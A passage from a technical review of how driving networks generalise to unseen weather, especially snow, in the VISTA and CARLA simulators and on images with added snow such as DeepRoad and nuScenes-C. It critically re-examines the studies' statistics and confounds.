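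For networks trained from scratch, most of the drop in performance came with the first change. The vision transformer fell from 100% in its training conditions to 63% with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three. The convolutional network fell to 41% with one change and hardly got worse with further changes.

Mallak and Maalouf also averaged the drop caused by each kind of change over different networks:

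| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to winter, dry to snow, cars to animals | about 24.5% |

These averages do not all cover the same networks, so they suggest only tentatively that towns and darkness are harder than snow and that rain hardly matters. The average for rain looks particularly unreliable. Every rainy test takes place in town, so a network trained on rural roads faces at least two changes at once. Testing the change from dry to rain alone requires a network trained in town on dry summer days. One BLIP-2 network had those conditions among the three in its training mixture, and it scored 93.1% in urban rain, 6.9 points below a perfect score. The average for rain seems to come from this single strong network, while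 the averages for towns and darkness include much weaker ones.

The recordings also differ in ways the five factors don't cover. In town, the BLIP-2 network trained on rural summer days scored 60.6% on a dry day, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% on a dry night. Rain and darkness are unlikely to make driving easier, so the dry daytime recordings probably contain harder streets, stronger shadows or some other difference that isn't tagged. The snowy recordings could likewise be easier for reasons other than the weather, for example if they show a straight road with clear edges.

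Going from autumn to spring had an even more extreme effect, an average drop of 84.6%, although the BLIP-2 network trained in summer handled both seasons easily. The autumn-trained network that the study describes learned from a single recording, so the drop may reflect a poor fit to one road more than a large difference between the seasons.

### Snow with and without pretrained features

The average drop of about 24.5% for snow is also misleading because some networks drove almost as well in snow, while others could not drive on it at all. Two related papers that used nearly the same conditions in VISTA published the snow scores of individual networks. Wang and colleagues introduced the method of taking a separate BLIP-2 description for each patch. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, modified it by hiding a random half of the patches from the steering network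 in every frame. They reasoned that each patch's description contains a lot of information about the other patches, which might lead a network to rely on accidental patterns.

Both papers measured what share of a roughly 20-second episode the car drove before failing. The car failed if it left the lane, hit or nearly hit an object, or pointed more than 30 degrees away from the lane's direction. Each score is an average over 100 episodes. The networks had trained on rural summer days.

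| Network | Rural summer day | Rural spring day | Rural summer night | Rural winter snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Features of segmented regions | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Features from inside a vision transformer | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| BLIP-2 patch features | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| BLIP-2, random half of the patches | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

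Snow was the worst condition for the convolutional network trained from scratch. Its score of 0.14 means that it lasted less than three seconds on average. The Tartu camera networks also failed immediately on snow, although they had a colour fault as well. For the networks with BLIP-2 patch features, snow was among the easiest conditions. The difference between 0.96 and 0.99 is too small to show that hiding patches helps on snow in particular. Nine variants of the method scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on snow, with no clear relation between the score and the share of patches kept.

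A foundation model does not guarantee this robustness. The network in the second row also used one, but it divided the image into regions and then described each separately. It did badly even in spring. Wang and colleagues suggest that separating a region from the rest of the image removes useful context, since a piece of rural road on its own is just an indistinct yellowish area.

Patch features may help on snow because they describe a patch partly by what it shows, such as road or trees, so that a snowy road and a dry one receive similar descriptions even though their pixels differ. Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. BLIP-2 places images and words in the same numerical space, so they could replace the description of each patch with that of the closest word or phrase from a short list. A network trained only on images still scored 0.66 when it drove on these verbal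 descriptions alone. It scored 0.27 when the list contained only "car", "road", "tree" and "sky". The network evidently relied partly on the kind of information that words can express. But the test did not compare snowy and dry roads, so it supports the explanation without establishing it.

The foundation models were probably trained on plenty of images of snow, since their developers used very large image collections, many of which must contain winter scenes. So although snow was new to the small steering network in these experiments, it was probably not new to the whole system. The result shows that training a car to cope with snow may not require recordings of driving on snow, provided that part of the system has learned elsewhere what snow looks like, but it doesn't show that a system trained without any images of snow would generalise to it.

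None of the three studies reports driving a real car on a snowy road. Wang and colleagues tested their BLIP-2 network on a rural track in summer, and Mallak, Aasi and colleagues drove in a park and an underground garage in spring. The summer test also gives reason to doubt the replay scores. The BLIP-2 network had no lane-keeping failures, but the network trained from scratch had 7.3 per kilometre, despite a perfect score on rural summer days in VISTA. Some decline was to be expected, because the test took place on a different stretch of road two years after the training recordings. But since a network with a perfect replay score could still drive very poorly in the same season, there is no reason to trust a score of 0.99 on snow more.

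Computing speed is another obstacle. In Mallak and Maalouf's measurements, the vision transformer trained from scratch needed 17 milliseconds per decision and the BLIP-2 network 2,355. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 33 metres before BLIP-2 produced a decision. Wang and colleagues managed about three decisions per second on their car, which would be one every 4.6 metres at 50 km/h. DINO took only about 2.4 times as long as the transformer trained from scratch and still averaged 84.0%, so it looks like the more practical choice.

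### Snow as training data

If a network trained in summer drives poorly in snow, engineers might try training on snow instead. Mallak and Maalouf trained three vision transformers from scratch on five recordings each, from rural summer, spring and snowy winter days.

| Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry (RSuDDC) | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
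| Spring, dry (RSpDDC) | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 45.4% |
| Winter, snow (RWSDC) | 97.95% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |

The researchers conclude that training on winter snow gives the best robustness to a single change, and they recommend it for cars that will meet one change at a time. The list of environments does not support this. Winter and snow appear only together, in RWSDC and RWSDA, so moving from RWSDC to another season also changes the weather. Every urban or night-time condition is at least three changes away. The only test one change away is RWSDA, which replaces the cars with animals and keeps the same season, weather, scene and light. The 97.95% figure therefore appears to come from one condition, in which the network drove on snow after training on snow.

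The averages in the first column therefore come from very different tests. For the summer network, one change could mean a town or a dark road. For the spring network, it could mean summer, autumn or animals, and for the winter network, it could mean only animals.

The 49.1% figure covers the three conditions on the published list that are exactly two changes away from RWSDC: dry rural days with cars in spring, summer and autumn. The network trained on snow therefore managed only about half of an ordinary drive once the snow was gone. Its overall average was 50.9%, no better than the summer network's 52.4%. If the 50.9% covers all fifteen other conditions, leaving out the one with snow lowers it to about 47.5%. These results give little reason to think that snow makes a better training set.

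Adding other conditions to the training set did not clearly help on snow either. The BLIP-2 network scored 99.1% on snow after training only on rural summer days, 99.4% with summer nights added, and 94.1% with urban summer days added as well. Adding rural nights alone did help on dry urban days, raising the network's score from 60.6% to 70.1%. No training mixture combined summer with snow, the obvious choice for a car that has to drive all year.

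The study also reports that more data raised average performance by 11.8 points, from 45.4% with five recordings to 57.2% with fourteen. But the five recordings were from spring and the fourteen from summer. Five summer recordings gave 52.4%, so the change of season accounts for 7 points of the increase and the nine additional recordings for 4.8.

### The limits of short drives on replayed snow

Each of Mallak and Maalouf's episodes lasts 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or 6.7 seconds, which is little time for small errors to add up. A car that drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second moves only 67 centimetres in that time and may still be in its lane at the end.

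The Tartu results show how much this could hide. On snow the lidar networks needed about 3.2 takeovers per kilometre. At 25 km/h a car covers 46 metres in one of these episodes, so under the Poisson model used earlier the probability of no takeover is

P = e^(−3.2 × 0.046) ≈ 0.86

At the autumn rate of 0.28 takeovers per kilometre, the success rate is about 99%. An elevenfold increase in takeovers would lower it only to 86%, so networks that needed a human every 45 seconds would look fairly competent.

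A hundred episodes add up to about eleven minutes of driving. If one of them ends in failure, which roughly matches a score of 99.1%, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4% per episode, or from one failure every seven hours to one every two minutes. This range is approximate because it is unclear exactly what the score measures. The study defines success as completing all 200 steps and also reports the average share of steps completed. A hundred episodes alone can't produce a success rate of 99.1%, so the published figures either average several sets of episodes or measure the share completed.

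The amount of snowy road is probably small too. *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023) describes the group's VISTA recordings as roughly two hours of driving in different seasons, weather and light, about 200,000 images in total. *Drive Anywhere* and *See Less, Drive Better* also used about two hours. VISTA can add moving agents to a recorded road, so the tests with cars and with animals may well use the same recordings. In that case the sixteen conditions use only eight kinds of recording, one of which has snow. If the two hours were divided evenly, about fifteen minutes would be snowy. More episodes on those roads would narrow the statistical interval but would not show how well a network drives in a blizzard, through dirty slush or on a road without visible edges.

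The study has no recording of a dry winter day, so it can't separate the effect of snow from that of low sun or bare trees. If a network drove well on a dry winter day and failed on snow, the snow would be the likely cause. The study also doesn't test snow at night or in town, although night and town were the two changes that reduced performance most on average.

Replay also leaves out grip. *VISTA 2.0* moves the car with a kinematic model, which calculates the path from the steering and speed without considering the forces on the tyres. Gym-Khana's *Dynamic Models*, a documentation page for another driving simulator, describes such a model as suitable for low speeds at which tyre slip is negligible. To follow a curve of radius r at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of

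a = v²/r

A car needs a lateral acceleration of 3.2 m/s² to follow a curve with a radius of 60 metres at 50 km/h. If the snow can provide only 2 m/s², the tightest curve the car can follow at that speed has a radius of 96 metres, so a real car would slide towards the outside of the bend. The virtual car in VISTA follows the 60-metre curve as if the road were dry. A network could therefore take every snowy bend in VISTA at dry-road speed and still get a perfect score.

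## Unseen weather in the CARLA simulator

CARLA renders its streets by computer, so researchers can repeat the same route and change only the weather. VISTA's recordings do not allow this, because snowy and dry recordings may show different roads. But CARLA has no snow, and two CARLA benchmarks, from 2017 and 2019, test models in weather much like that in their training data.

### Rain, fog and dust, but no snow

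*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator with 14 presets, which are ready-made combinations of weather and light. They range from clear midday to hard rain at sunset. They differ in cloud, rain, puddles and the position of the sun, and none has snow.

Later versions let researchers set each property separately. In the versions that use the Unreal Engine 4 graphics engine, the source file *WeatherParameters.h* contains 14 settings: cloudiness, precipitation, puddles, wetness, wind, dust storms, two angles for the sun, three settings for fog and three for the scattering of light. CARLA moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 in December 2024, as MattRoweEAIF (2024) announced in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, but its reference page for the new engine lists the same settings. CARLA's *Weather.h*, which has a 2026 copyright notice, includes effects for rain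 and dust storms but none for snow.

Version 0.9.16 offers two possible ways around this. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes a link to NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer1, a model that changes the weather and other visual features of simulated video to match a written prompt. The announcement does not mention snow, but a prompt might well produce it. Restyling the video of a finished drive would still give only an open-loop test. The same version supports NuRec, which reconstructs a scene from real sensor recordings and shows it from new viewpoints. A team with a recording of a snowy street could in principle let a model drive through the reconstruction, much as in VISTA.

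CARLA's weather does not seem to make the road slippery. Cloudiness and precipitation affect only the camera, according to CARLA's own descriptions of its weather settings, as repeated in the documentation for Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios. None of the 14 settings controls friction. A model driving in heavy rain therefore has to handle a different image, but the car presumably brakes and corners as it would on a dry road.

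Researchers also need to check that a weather setting has changed the image. According to a comment in *Weather.h*, the sun, fog and atmosphere in the new engine stay as they were saved with the map, whatever weather the researcher chooses, unless an extra function is called. A model tested without that call could score the same in every weather setting because the image hardly changed.

### Which weathers the benchmarks hold back

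Both benchmarks use Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, for training and Town 2, which has 1.4 km, for testing. Both also keep two weathers out of the training data, though Codevilla and colleagues chose a slightly different pair for their 2019 benchmark, NoCrash.

| Benchmark | Training weather | Test weather |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | Clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, daytime after rain | Cloudy daytime, soft rain at sunset |
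| NoCrash, 2019 | Clear noon, clear noon after rain, heavy rain at noon, clear sunset | After rain at sunset, soft rain at sunset |

Each property of the test weathers, taken alone, lies within the training range. The models had already driven in sunset light, in rain and past puddles, and a cloudy day falls between a clear one and a rainy one. The sunset test presets are new because they combine sunset with rain or puddles, which no training preset does.

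To estimate roughly how far this takes a model from its training data, we can give each weather two coordinates: light, from 0 at noon to 1 at sunset, and rain, from 0 for none to 1 for heavy. Clear noon is (0, 0), clear sunset is (1, 0) and heavy rain at noon is (0, 1). If soft rain counts as 0.3, soft rain at sunset is (1, 0.3). Its coordinates add up to 1.3, but those of any mixture of the training weathers add up to at most 1, so it is not such a mixture. Each coordinate is still within the range of the training data. Snow would need a third coordinate, on which every training weather is 0.

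Not every paper kept to the split. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) describes an agent trained by rewarding good driving instead of having it copy an expert. The team first trained the agent in every weather, so the main paper has results only for familiar weather. They retrained it after the paper was accepted and put the results for unseen weather in the supplement.

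### A new town does more harm than new weather

The 2017 imitation model received a front-camera image, the car's speed and a command for the next junction, and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. It had learned from about 14 hours of human driving. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h, even if it hit something on the way.

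Codevilla and colleagues later tested a stronger model on the same benchmark. It had a deeper image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and also learned to predict the car's speed. They trained it five times and reported the best result. The table shows the percentage of trips each model completed.

| Model and task | Town 1, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 2, new weather |
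|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, driving straight | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| 2017, one turn | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| 2017, navigation on empty roads | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| 2017, navigation in traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| 2019, navigation on empty roads | 95 | 96 | 69 | 92 |
| 2019, navigation in traffic | 92 | 96 | 66 | 90 |

On empty roads, new weather lowered the 2017 model's success rate by 2 percentage points, and a new town lowered it by 46. The difference is larger per kilometre, because navigation trips averaged 770 metres in Town 1 and 360 metres in Town 2. Under the Poisson model used earlier, the success rates correspond to 0.20 failures per kilometre in training conditions, 0.23 in new weather and 2.5 in the new town. New weather therefore raised the failure rate by about 16%, while the new town multiplied it by 13.

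Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered four weathers but only one town. The model learned from the varied weather to ignore some changes in light and colour, but Town 2 had textures and objects that were not in the training data. This explanation seems right, and it limits what the result can show about snow, because the model was trained on the kind of variation in the test.

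On the navigation tasks in Town 2, both models did better in new weather than in the weather they had trained in. For the 2017 model, the rise from 40% to 44% could be due to chance. The paper gives 25 trips for each set of weathers, but it also reports a score of 86%, which is impossible with 25 trips. The 2017 model's figures fit 25 trips in each weather, or 100 trips in the four training weathers and 50 in the two new ones. If so, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 21. On the two simpler tasks, the 2017 model did worse in new weather. Its success rate fell from 59% to 48% on trips with one turn and from 97% to 80% on driving straight, and the second drop is harder to attribute to chance.

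The success rate also does not show how often the car collided with things. In Town 1 with traffic, the 2017 model completed 83% of trips in familiar weather and 82% in new weather, but the average distance between collisions fell from 3.26 km to 1.86 km for other cars and from 5.38 km to 4.05 km for stationary objects. However, in new weather the car hit pedestrians less often and strayed less often onto the pavement or into the opposite lane.

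### NoCrash results by weather and traffic

Codevilla and colleagues designed NoCrash so that a trip fails as soon as the car collides with more than a set force. They also varied the traffic. They trained their main model on ten hours of driving by a program with access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of successful trips, with the standard deviation over three test runs.

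| Traffic | Town 1, training weather | Town 1, new weather | Town 2, training weather | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 66 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| Regular | 83 ± 0 | 77 ± 1 | 49 ± 5 | 56 ± 2 |
| Dense | 42 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 23 ± 1 | 24 ± 8 |

In Town 1, new weather changed the success rate by 6 points at most, while dense traffic lowered it by 55. The standard deviations given for these rates come from testing the same trained network repeatedly, and retraining it changes the results more. Over twelve training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, success varied by 4 points on empty roads, 12 in regular traffic and 38 in dense traffic. Without the ImageNet training, it varied by 23, 26 and 42 points. The paper labels these figures as variance but interprets them as the amount by which success can change. In dense traffic, the variation between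 training runs could easily hide the effect of weather.

The rise from 66% to 90% on the empty roads of Town 2 is too large to explain this way. The car hit a stationary object on 21% of these trips in training weather but on only 5% in new weather. Nobody tested why, but shadows may be part of the reason, since Town 2 has different shadow patterns and three of the four training weathers have clear skies.

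New weather raised the success rate by 24 points for one network but lowered it by 17 for another that differed only in having more training data. The second network, trained on 100 hours of driving in the same four weathers, completed 72% of the empty-road trips in Town 2 in training weather and 55% in new weather. In new weather it rarely hit anything, but it ran out of time on 42% of trips. Codevilla and colleagues found that networks with more data were more likely to stop and never start again, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary from one moment to the next.

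### Why a harmless change of weather is weak evidence

A model's score in new weather depends on how difficult that weather is as well as on how unfamiliar it is. Let S(A, B) be the success rate of a model that trained in weather A and drives in weather B. The drop in performance from A to B then has two parts:

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

The first bracket measures how much harder B is for a model that has trained in it. The second measures how much worse a model does in B because it has not trained in it, and this is the part that matters for generalisation. Neither benchmark includes a model that trained in the test weathers, so S(B, B) is unknown and the two parts cannot be separated.

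Suppose the 2019 model would have completed 99% of its empty-road trips in Town 2 in the new weathers if it had trained in them. In the original benchmark, it scored 69% in training weather and 92% in new weather. The first bracket is then 69 − 99 = −30 and the second is 99 − 92 = 7. Easier weather would have added 30 points and unfamiliarity would have removed 7, for a net gain of 23.

In the 2017 study, the test weather was clearly easier for the modular driving system, which completed 80% of navigation trips in training weather and 94% in new weather in the same town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that the perception software happened to work better in the two test weathers.

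### Training for new weather without new steering data

A model trained in only one weather can do much worse in CARLA's other weathers. Khan, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions*, collected 6,500 images in one weather in Town 2, 3,200 of them with the correct steering. They trained a network on these 3,200 images and tested it in Town 1 in all 15 weathers in their version of CARLA.

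They then used this network as a teacher for a second network, the student. Image-translation networks redrew the original pictures in ten other weather conditions while keeping the shape of the road. The teacher calculated a steering angle from each original picture, and the student learned to give the same angle from the redrawn version. If a picture came with the correct steering, the student could learn from that too. The method works because changing the weather alters how the road looks but not which way it bends.

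Khan and colleagues tested the car on turns, starting it just before each bend at a fixed throttle setting, and measured the percentage of time it stayed in its lane. For comparison, they also trained a network with correct steering for all 15 weathers in Town 1. The table shows their results averaged over groups of weathers.

| Weathers | Teacher | Student | Trained in all weathers |
|---|---|---|---|
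| The one with steering data | 92.2 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Ten with redrawn images | 51.9 | 81.3 | 97.6 |
| Four with neither | 69.5 | 87.5 | 98.6 |
| All fifteen | 59.3 | 83.8 | 98.0 |

The comparison network provides a rough control for the difficulty of each weather, which the two benchmarks lack. It stayed in its lane at least 93.9% of the time in every weather, so none of them was very difficult for a network that had trained in it. The teacher fell to 32.5% in its worst weather, and most of this drop must come from unfamiliarity. The comparison network had also trained in the test town, but in the weather the teacher trained in, this advantage can account for only about 8 points. The 32.5% may overstate the teacher's ability, since a car that never turned would still be in its lane at the start of each bend.

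The student did much better in the ten redrawn weathers, but these were not unseen, because the translation networks were trained on images of each one. The method saves the work of recording correct steering. For snow, a team would need pictures of snowy roads but no recordings of people driving on them.

The four remaining weathers are a better test of generalisation, and on them the student raised the average from 69.5% to 87.5%. But CARLA's presets combine a few levels of cloud, rain and light, and the student's training data included eleven of the fifteen, so that data probably contained conditions close to each of the other four.

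### From Oxford recordings to simulated fog

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization for Vision-based Driving Trajectory Generation*, trained models on real recordings from the Oxford Radar RobotCar dataset, which covers 280 km of driving around Oxford, and then had them drive in CARLA. The models planned a path from a camera image, a small route map and the car's speed. The planned path also determined how fast the car went, so the test covered speed control as well as steering.

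The researchers wanted their model to use features of the image that lead to the right path in every environment, and to disregard those that happen to work in only one. Their method has an encoder Φ, which turns the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder G with parameters w, which turns that list into a path. They first trained the decoder to produce realistic paths without any images. They then fixed it and trained the encoder to minimise

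Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ, G) + λ‖∇w Rᵉ(Φ, G)‖²]

Here Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The gradient ∇w Rᵉ measures how much a small change in the decoder would alter the error in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, slightly changing the decoder would not reduce the error in any of them. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder towards features that a single decoder can use in every environment.

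In an open-loop test, this method made the model worse on Oxford recordings and better elsewhere. Its average distance from the correct path was 0.85 metres on the Oxford data, compared with 0.60 for the same network with ordinary training. On CARLA recordings it was 0.92 metres, compared with 1.36. The closed-loop test measured the percentage of successful drives in Town 1. It also included ordinary training and four other methods. The table shows the two of these four with the highest average success: MixStyle, which mixes the visual styles of training images, and RIP, which runs five models and follows the most pessimistic one.

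| Method | Clear noon | Wet, cloudy sunset | Hard rain at sunset | Heavy fog in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 50 | 35 | 31 |
| MixStyle | 94 | 77 | 72 | 34 |
| RIP | 86 | 78 | 82 | 76 |
| New method | 94 | 82 | 100 | 79 |

The model with ordinary training, which had learned from real streets, failed none of its simulated drives at clear noon but more than two thirds of them in fog. The new method did far better in fog, but its lead over RIP was only 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of drives behind each percentage, so this lead may be due to chance. They also don't break the Oxford recordings down by weather, so it is unclear how unfamiliar rain was to these models.

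Heavy fog is the closest of these conditions to a snowstorm because it hides distant parts of the road. Unlike snow, though, it doesn't cover the lane markings or make the road and verge the same colour. Fog also calls for slower driving, but the model with ordinary training drove faster in it, averaging 36 km/h in heavy fog and 31 km/h at clear noon. RIP drove at about 13 km/h in all four weather conditions, and the new method drove at about 20 km/h at clear noon and in fog.

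## Adding snow to recorded images

CARLA has no snow, but a program can add snow to recorded images of ordinary driving. Researchers then compare the model's steering on the original image and on the altered one. Both images show the same view of the road.

This comparison is a metamorphic test, which checks a relation between two outputs and doesn't require knowing the right answer for each input. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still check that sin(−37°) equals −sin(37°), and a program that breaks this rule must contain an error. The usual rule for driving is that steering should stay the same when only the weather changes. This rule is much less reliable than the one for sines, because snow is sometimes a good reason to steer differently.

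### How DeepRoad generates snow

DeepTest was an early tool for testing driving networks. It rotated, shifted and blurred images, or added fog and rain with simple filters. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that DeepTest's fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture and its rain like lines drawn on top. If a network steers badly on such a picture, the reason may be that the picture is unrealistic. Snow is even harder to add with a filter, because it changes the road and the trees in different ways.

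DeepRoad uses UNIT, an image-translation method that learns from a set of clear images and a set of snowy ones. The images can be unpaired, meaning that no clear image needs a snowy match of the same place. Matching pairs would be very hard to collect, since a car would have to return to exactly the same spot in another season, with the same traffic around it.

UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each kind of picture. The encoder E₁ turns a clear picture into a list of numbers, and E₂ does the same for a snowy picture. Training pushes both encoders to describe the same content with the same numbers. The generators G₁ and G₂ turn such a list back into a clear picture or a snowy one. To add snow to a clear picture x, the program encodes it as clear and decodes it as snowy:

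τ(x) = G₂(E₁(x))

Training combines three penalties. The reconstruction penalty grows when a picture changes after passing through its own encoder and generator. The adversarial penalty comes from a further network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated snowy pictures from real ones. The cycle penalty grows when a clear picture differs from the original after a trip into snow and back:

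x ≈ G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x))))

The cycle penalty discourages the generator from discarding the road, because the reverse generator would then lack the information to restore it. However, the penalty does not guarantee that the road stays in the same place. If G₂ moved every road slightly to the left and G₁ moved it back, the penalty would still be zero.

This is a real concern because the two sets of pictures differed in more than weather. The clear ones came from highway drives published by Udacity, an online education company. The snowy ones were 1,000 frames from a single 29-minute YouTube video, recorded one January morning in Greenville, North Carolina. A generator can pass the discriminator's test by copying any difference between the two sets, including the position of the camera or the width of the road. If the generator moves the road in the image, a network that then steers differently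 may be responding correctly.

### Counting inconsistent steering

Zhang and colleagues tested three steering networks from a Udacity competition, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. They allowed for small changes in steering and counted the images on which the change exceeded a threshold ε:

IB = Σ 1[|f(x) − f(τ(x))| > ε]

Here f(x) is the network's steering angle for the original picture and f(τ(x)) its angle for the altered one. The table gives the counts.

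| Network and added weather | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The two Udacity recordings contain 15,212 and 5,614 frames, but the paper doesn't say which frames its inconsistency counts cover. If the snow test used only the longer recording, Autumn's steering changed by more than 10° on 76% of frames, Chauffeur's on 32% and Rwightman's on 2%. If it used both recordings, the shares are 56%, 23% and 2%. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so thousands of inconsistencies may come from far fewer scenes.

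Autumn may have done worst more because of the test than because of the snow. It steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between images, but UNIT redraws each frame separately. If the texture of the snow jumps from one frame to the next, the network receives motion that never happened. In the rain test, every one of Autumn's 5,279 inconsistent angles was off by more than 40°, which looks more like the effect of meaningless input than of a misjudged wet road. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Autumn did worst because it makes no use of earlier frames, but optical flow is calculated from them.

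The count also depends on the threshold, and 10° is generous for a highway. Suppose the angle refers to the steering wheel, the front wheels turn one fifteenth as far, and the axles are 2.8 metres apart. A change of 10° then puts the car on a curve with a radius of about 240 metres, and at 100 km/h it would move 1.6 metres sideways within a second. An error of 9° lasting that long would be nearly as dangerous, but the test would not count it. It would count a jump of 11° that lasts for one frame, even though that would hardly move the car.

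### When steering should change in snow

The same-steering rule compares a model with itself, not with a good driver, so a network that always steers straight ahead would get a perfect score, as it would on the Tartu team's whiteness measure. A network that makes the same mistake in clear weather and in snow would also pass. Rwightman was by far the most consistent network in the snow test, although Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the Udacity competition.

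The rule makes sense for a light snowfall over a visible road. In deeper snow, a driver may follow the ruts left by other cars, keep away from a drift at the verge or begin a turn earlier because the tyres slip. If snow hides the road completely, the altered picture may not contain enough information for anyone to choose the original steering angle, so a model can break the rule without making a mistake.

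In the opposite, more dangerous case, a model that ignores snow altogether can get a perfect score, as in VISTA, because the test doesn't cover speed. Passing the test is a reasonable requirement for a network that steers by the shape of the road, but it doesn't show that the network could drive in winter.

A later version of DeepRoad added a check, similar to a simple failure predictor, that rejects images too far from the training set. Images of heavy snow are almost always far from a training set of sunny highways, so a strict check would reject many of the images on which the network is most likely to fail.

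### nuScenes-C and snow made by rule

Other researchers add snow with a fixed procedure instead of a trained generator. nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 recorded city scenes, each 20 seconds long. nuScenes-C alters the nuScenes validation scenes with 27 types of corruption, including snow, rain and fog, at five levels of severity. According to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), nuScenes-C was designed to test object detectors, which are scored by how well they find ten kinds of object.

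*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a different benchmark that is also called nuScenes-C, with eight corruptions at three severities. The settings it lists for snow indicate that the program generates random brightness values, enlarges them into specks, keeps those above a threshold, blurs them into streaks and blends the result with the photograph.

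The average brightness value is 0.1 for easy snow, 0.2 for moderate and 0.55 for hard, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for all three. The thresholds are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. If the values follow a normal distribution and we ignore the enlargement, about 9% of them exceed the threshold in easy snow, 16% in moderate and 12% in hard. Hard snow would therefore cover less of the picture than moderate snow, but with larger and brighter specks. None of the settings adds snow on the ground, which is probably the change that impaired the Tartu networks most. The lane markings and the edge of the road stay in place behind the flakes.

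In *GraphWorld*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the version of nuScenes-C with 27 types of corruption to test planners, which output a path instead of a steering angle. Their own planner, also called GraphWorld, represents how the car and nearby road users affect one another, and uses this to plan a path. The table compares it with three other planners, in percentages averaged over plans of one, two and three seconds.

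| Planner | Original images | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| MomAD | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GraphWorld | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Snow roughly doubled GraphWorld's collision rate and nearly quadrupled SparseDrive's, but these rates are based on very few collisions. The validation set has 150 scenes with about 40 annotated moments each, or about 6,000 in total. If each moment counts once, 0.08% is about five collisions, 0.17% about ten and 0.30% about eighteen. GraphWorld's lead over MomAD in snow would then be less than one collision. Its lead over SparseDrive is more convincing, but the moments are only half a second apart, so several of the collisions may come from the same scene. Song and colleagues don't say which of the five severities they used.

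An open-loop collision rate measures how often the planned path would hit other road users if they moved exactly as recorded, without reacting to the car. As in any open-loop test, the car never follows the plan. A path that leaves the road counts as safe if it hits no one. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, and GraphWorld also receives the car's recent position, speed and heading, so it may often produce a sensible path even when snow hides much of the view.

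The same paper shows that a low collision rate on recorded images doesn't guarantee good driving in a closed-loop test. SparseDrive and the GraphWorld version built on it both had a collision rate of 0.08% on the original nuScenes images. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, SparseDrive completed 17% of routes and the GraphWorld version 25%, even though both had been trained specifically for that benchmark.

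### Snow overlays and simulated snow

Altered images can also be used in a closed-loop test if the program adds the snow while the model is driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco did this in two simulators in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025). They collected 38 types of alteration from earlier research and kept 32, dropping those that made the road unrecognisable or the picture unrealistic. To set the highest severity, they strengthened each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, then went back one step. This partly answers the objection that no one could steer correctly on the altered picture, although it relies on the researchers' judgement of what was visible.

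In each simulator, the researchers trained a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and throttle, and tested it on ten roads at five severities. With the snow overlay, it completed 30% of these 50 drives in the Udacity simulator and 96% in the simulator for Donkey Car, a small model car. Without an overlay, it had completed every road in both. They attribute such differences to how the simulated cars move, because Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car does not. The two networks had also learned from different images, which may matter just as much.

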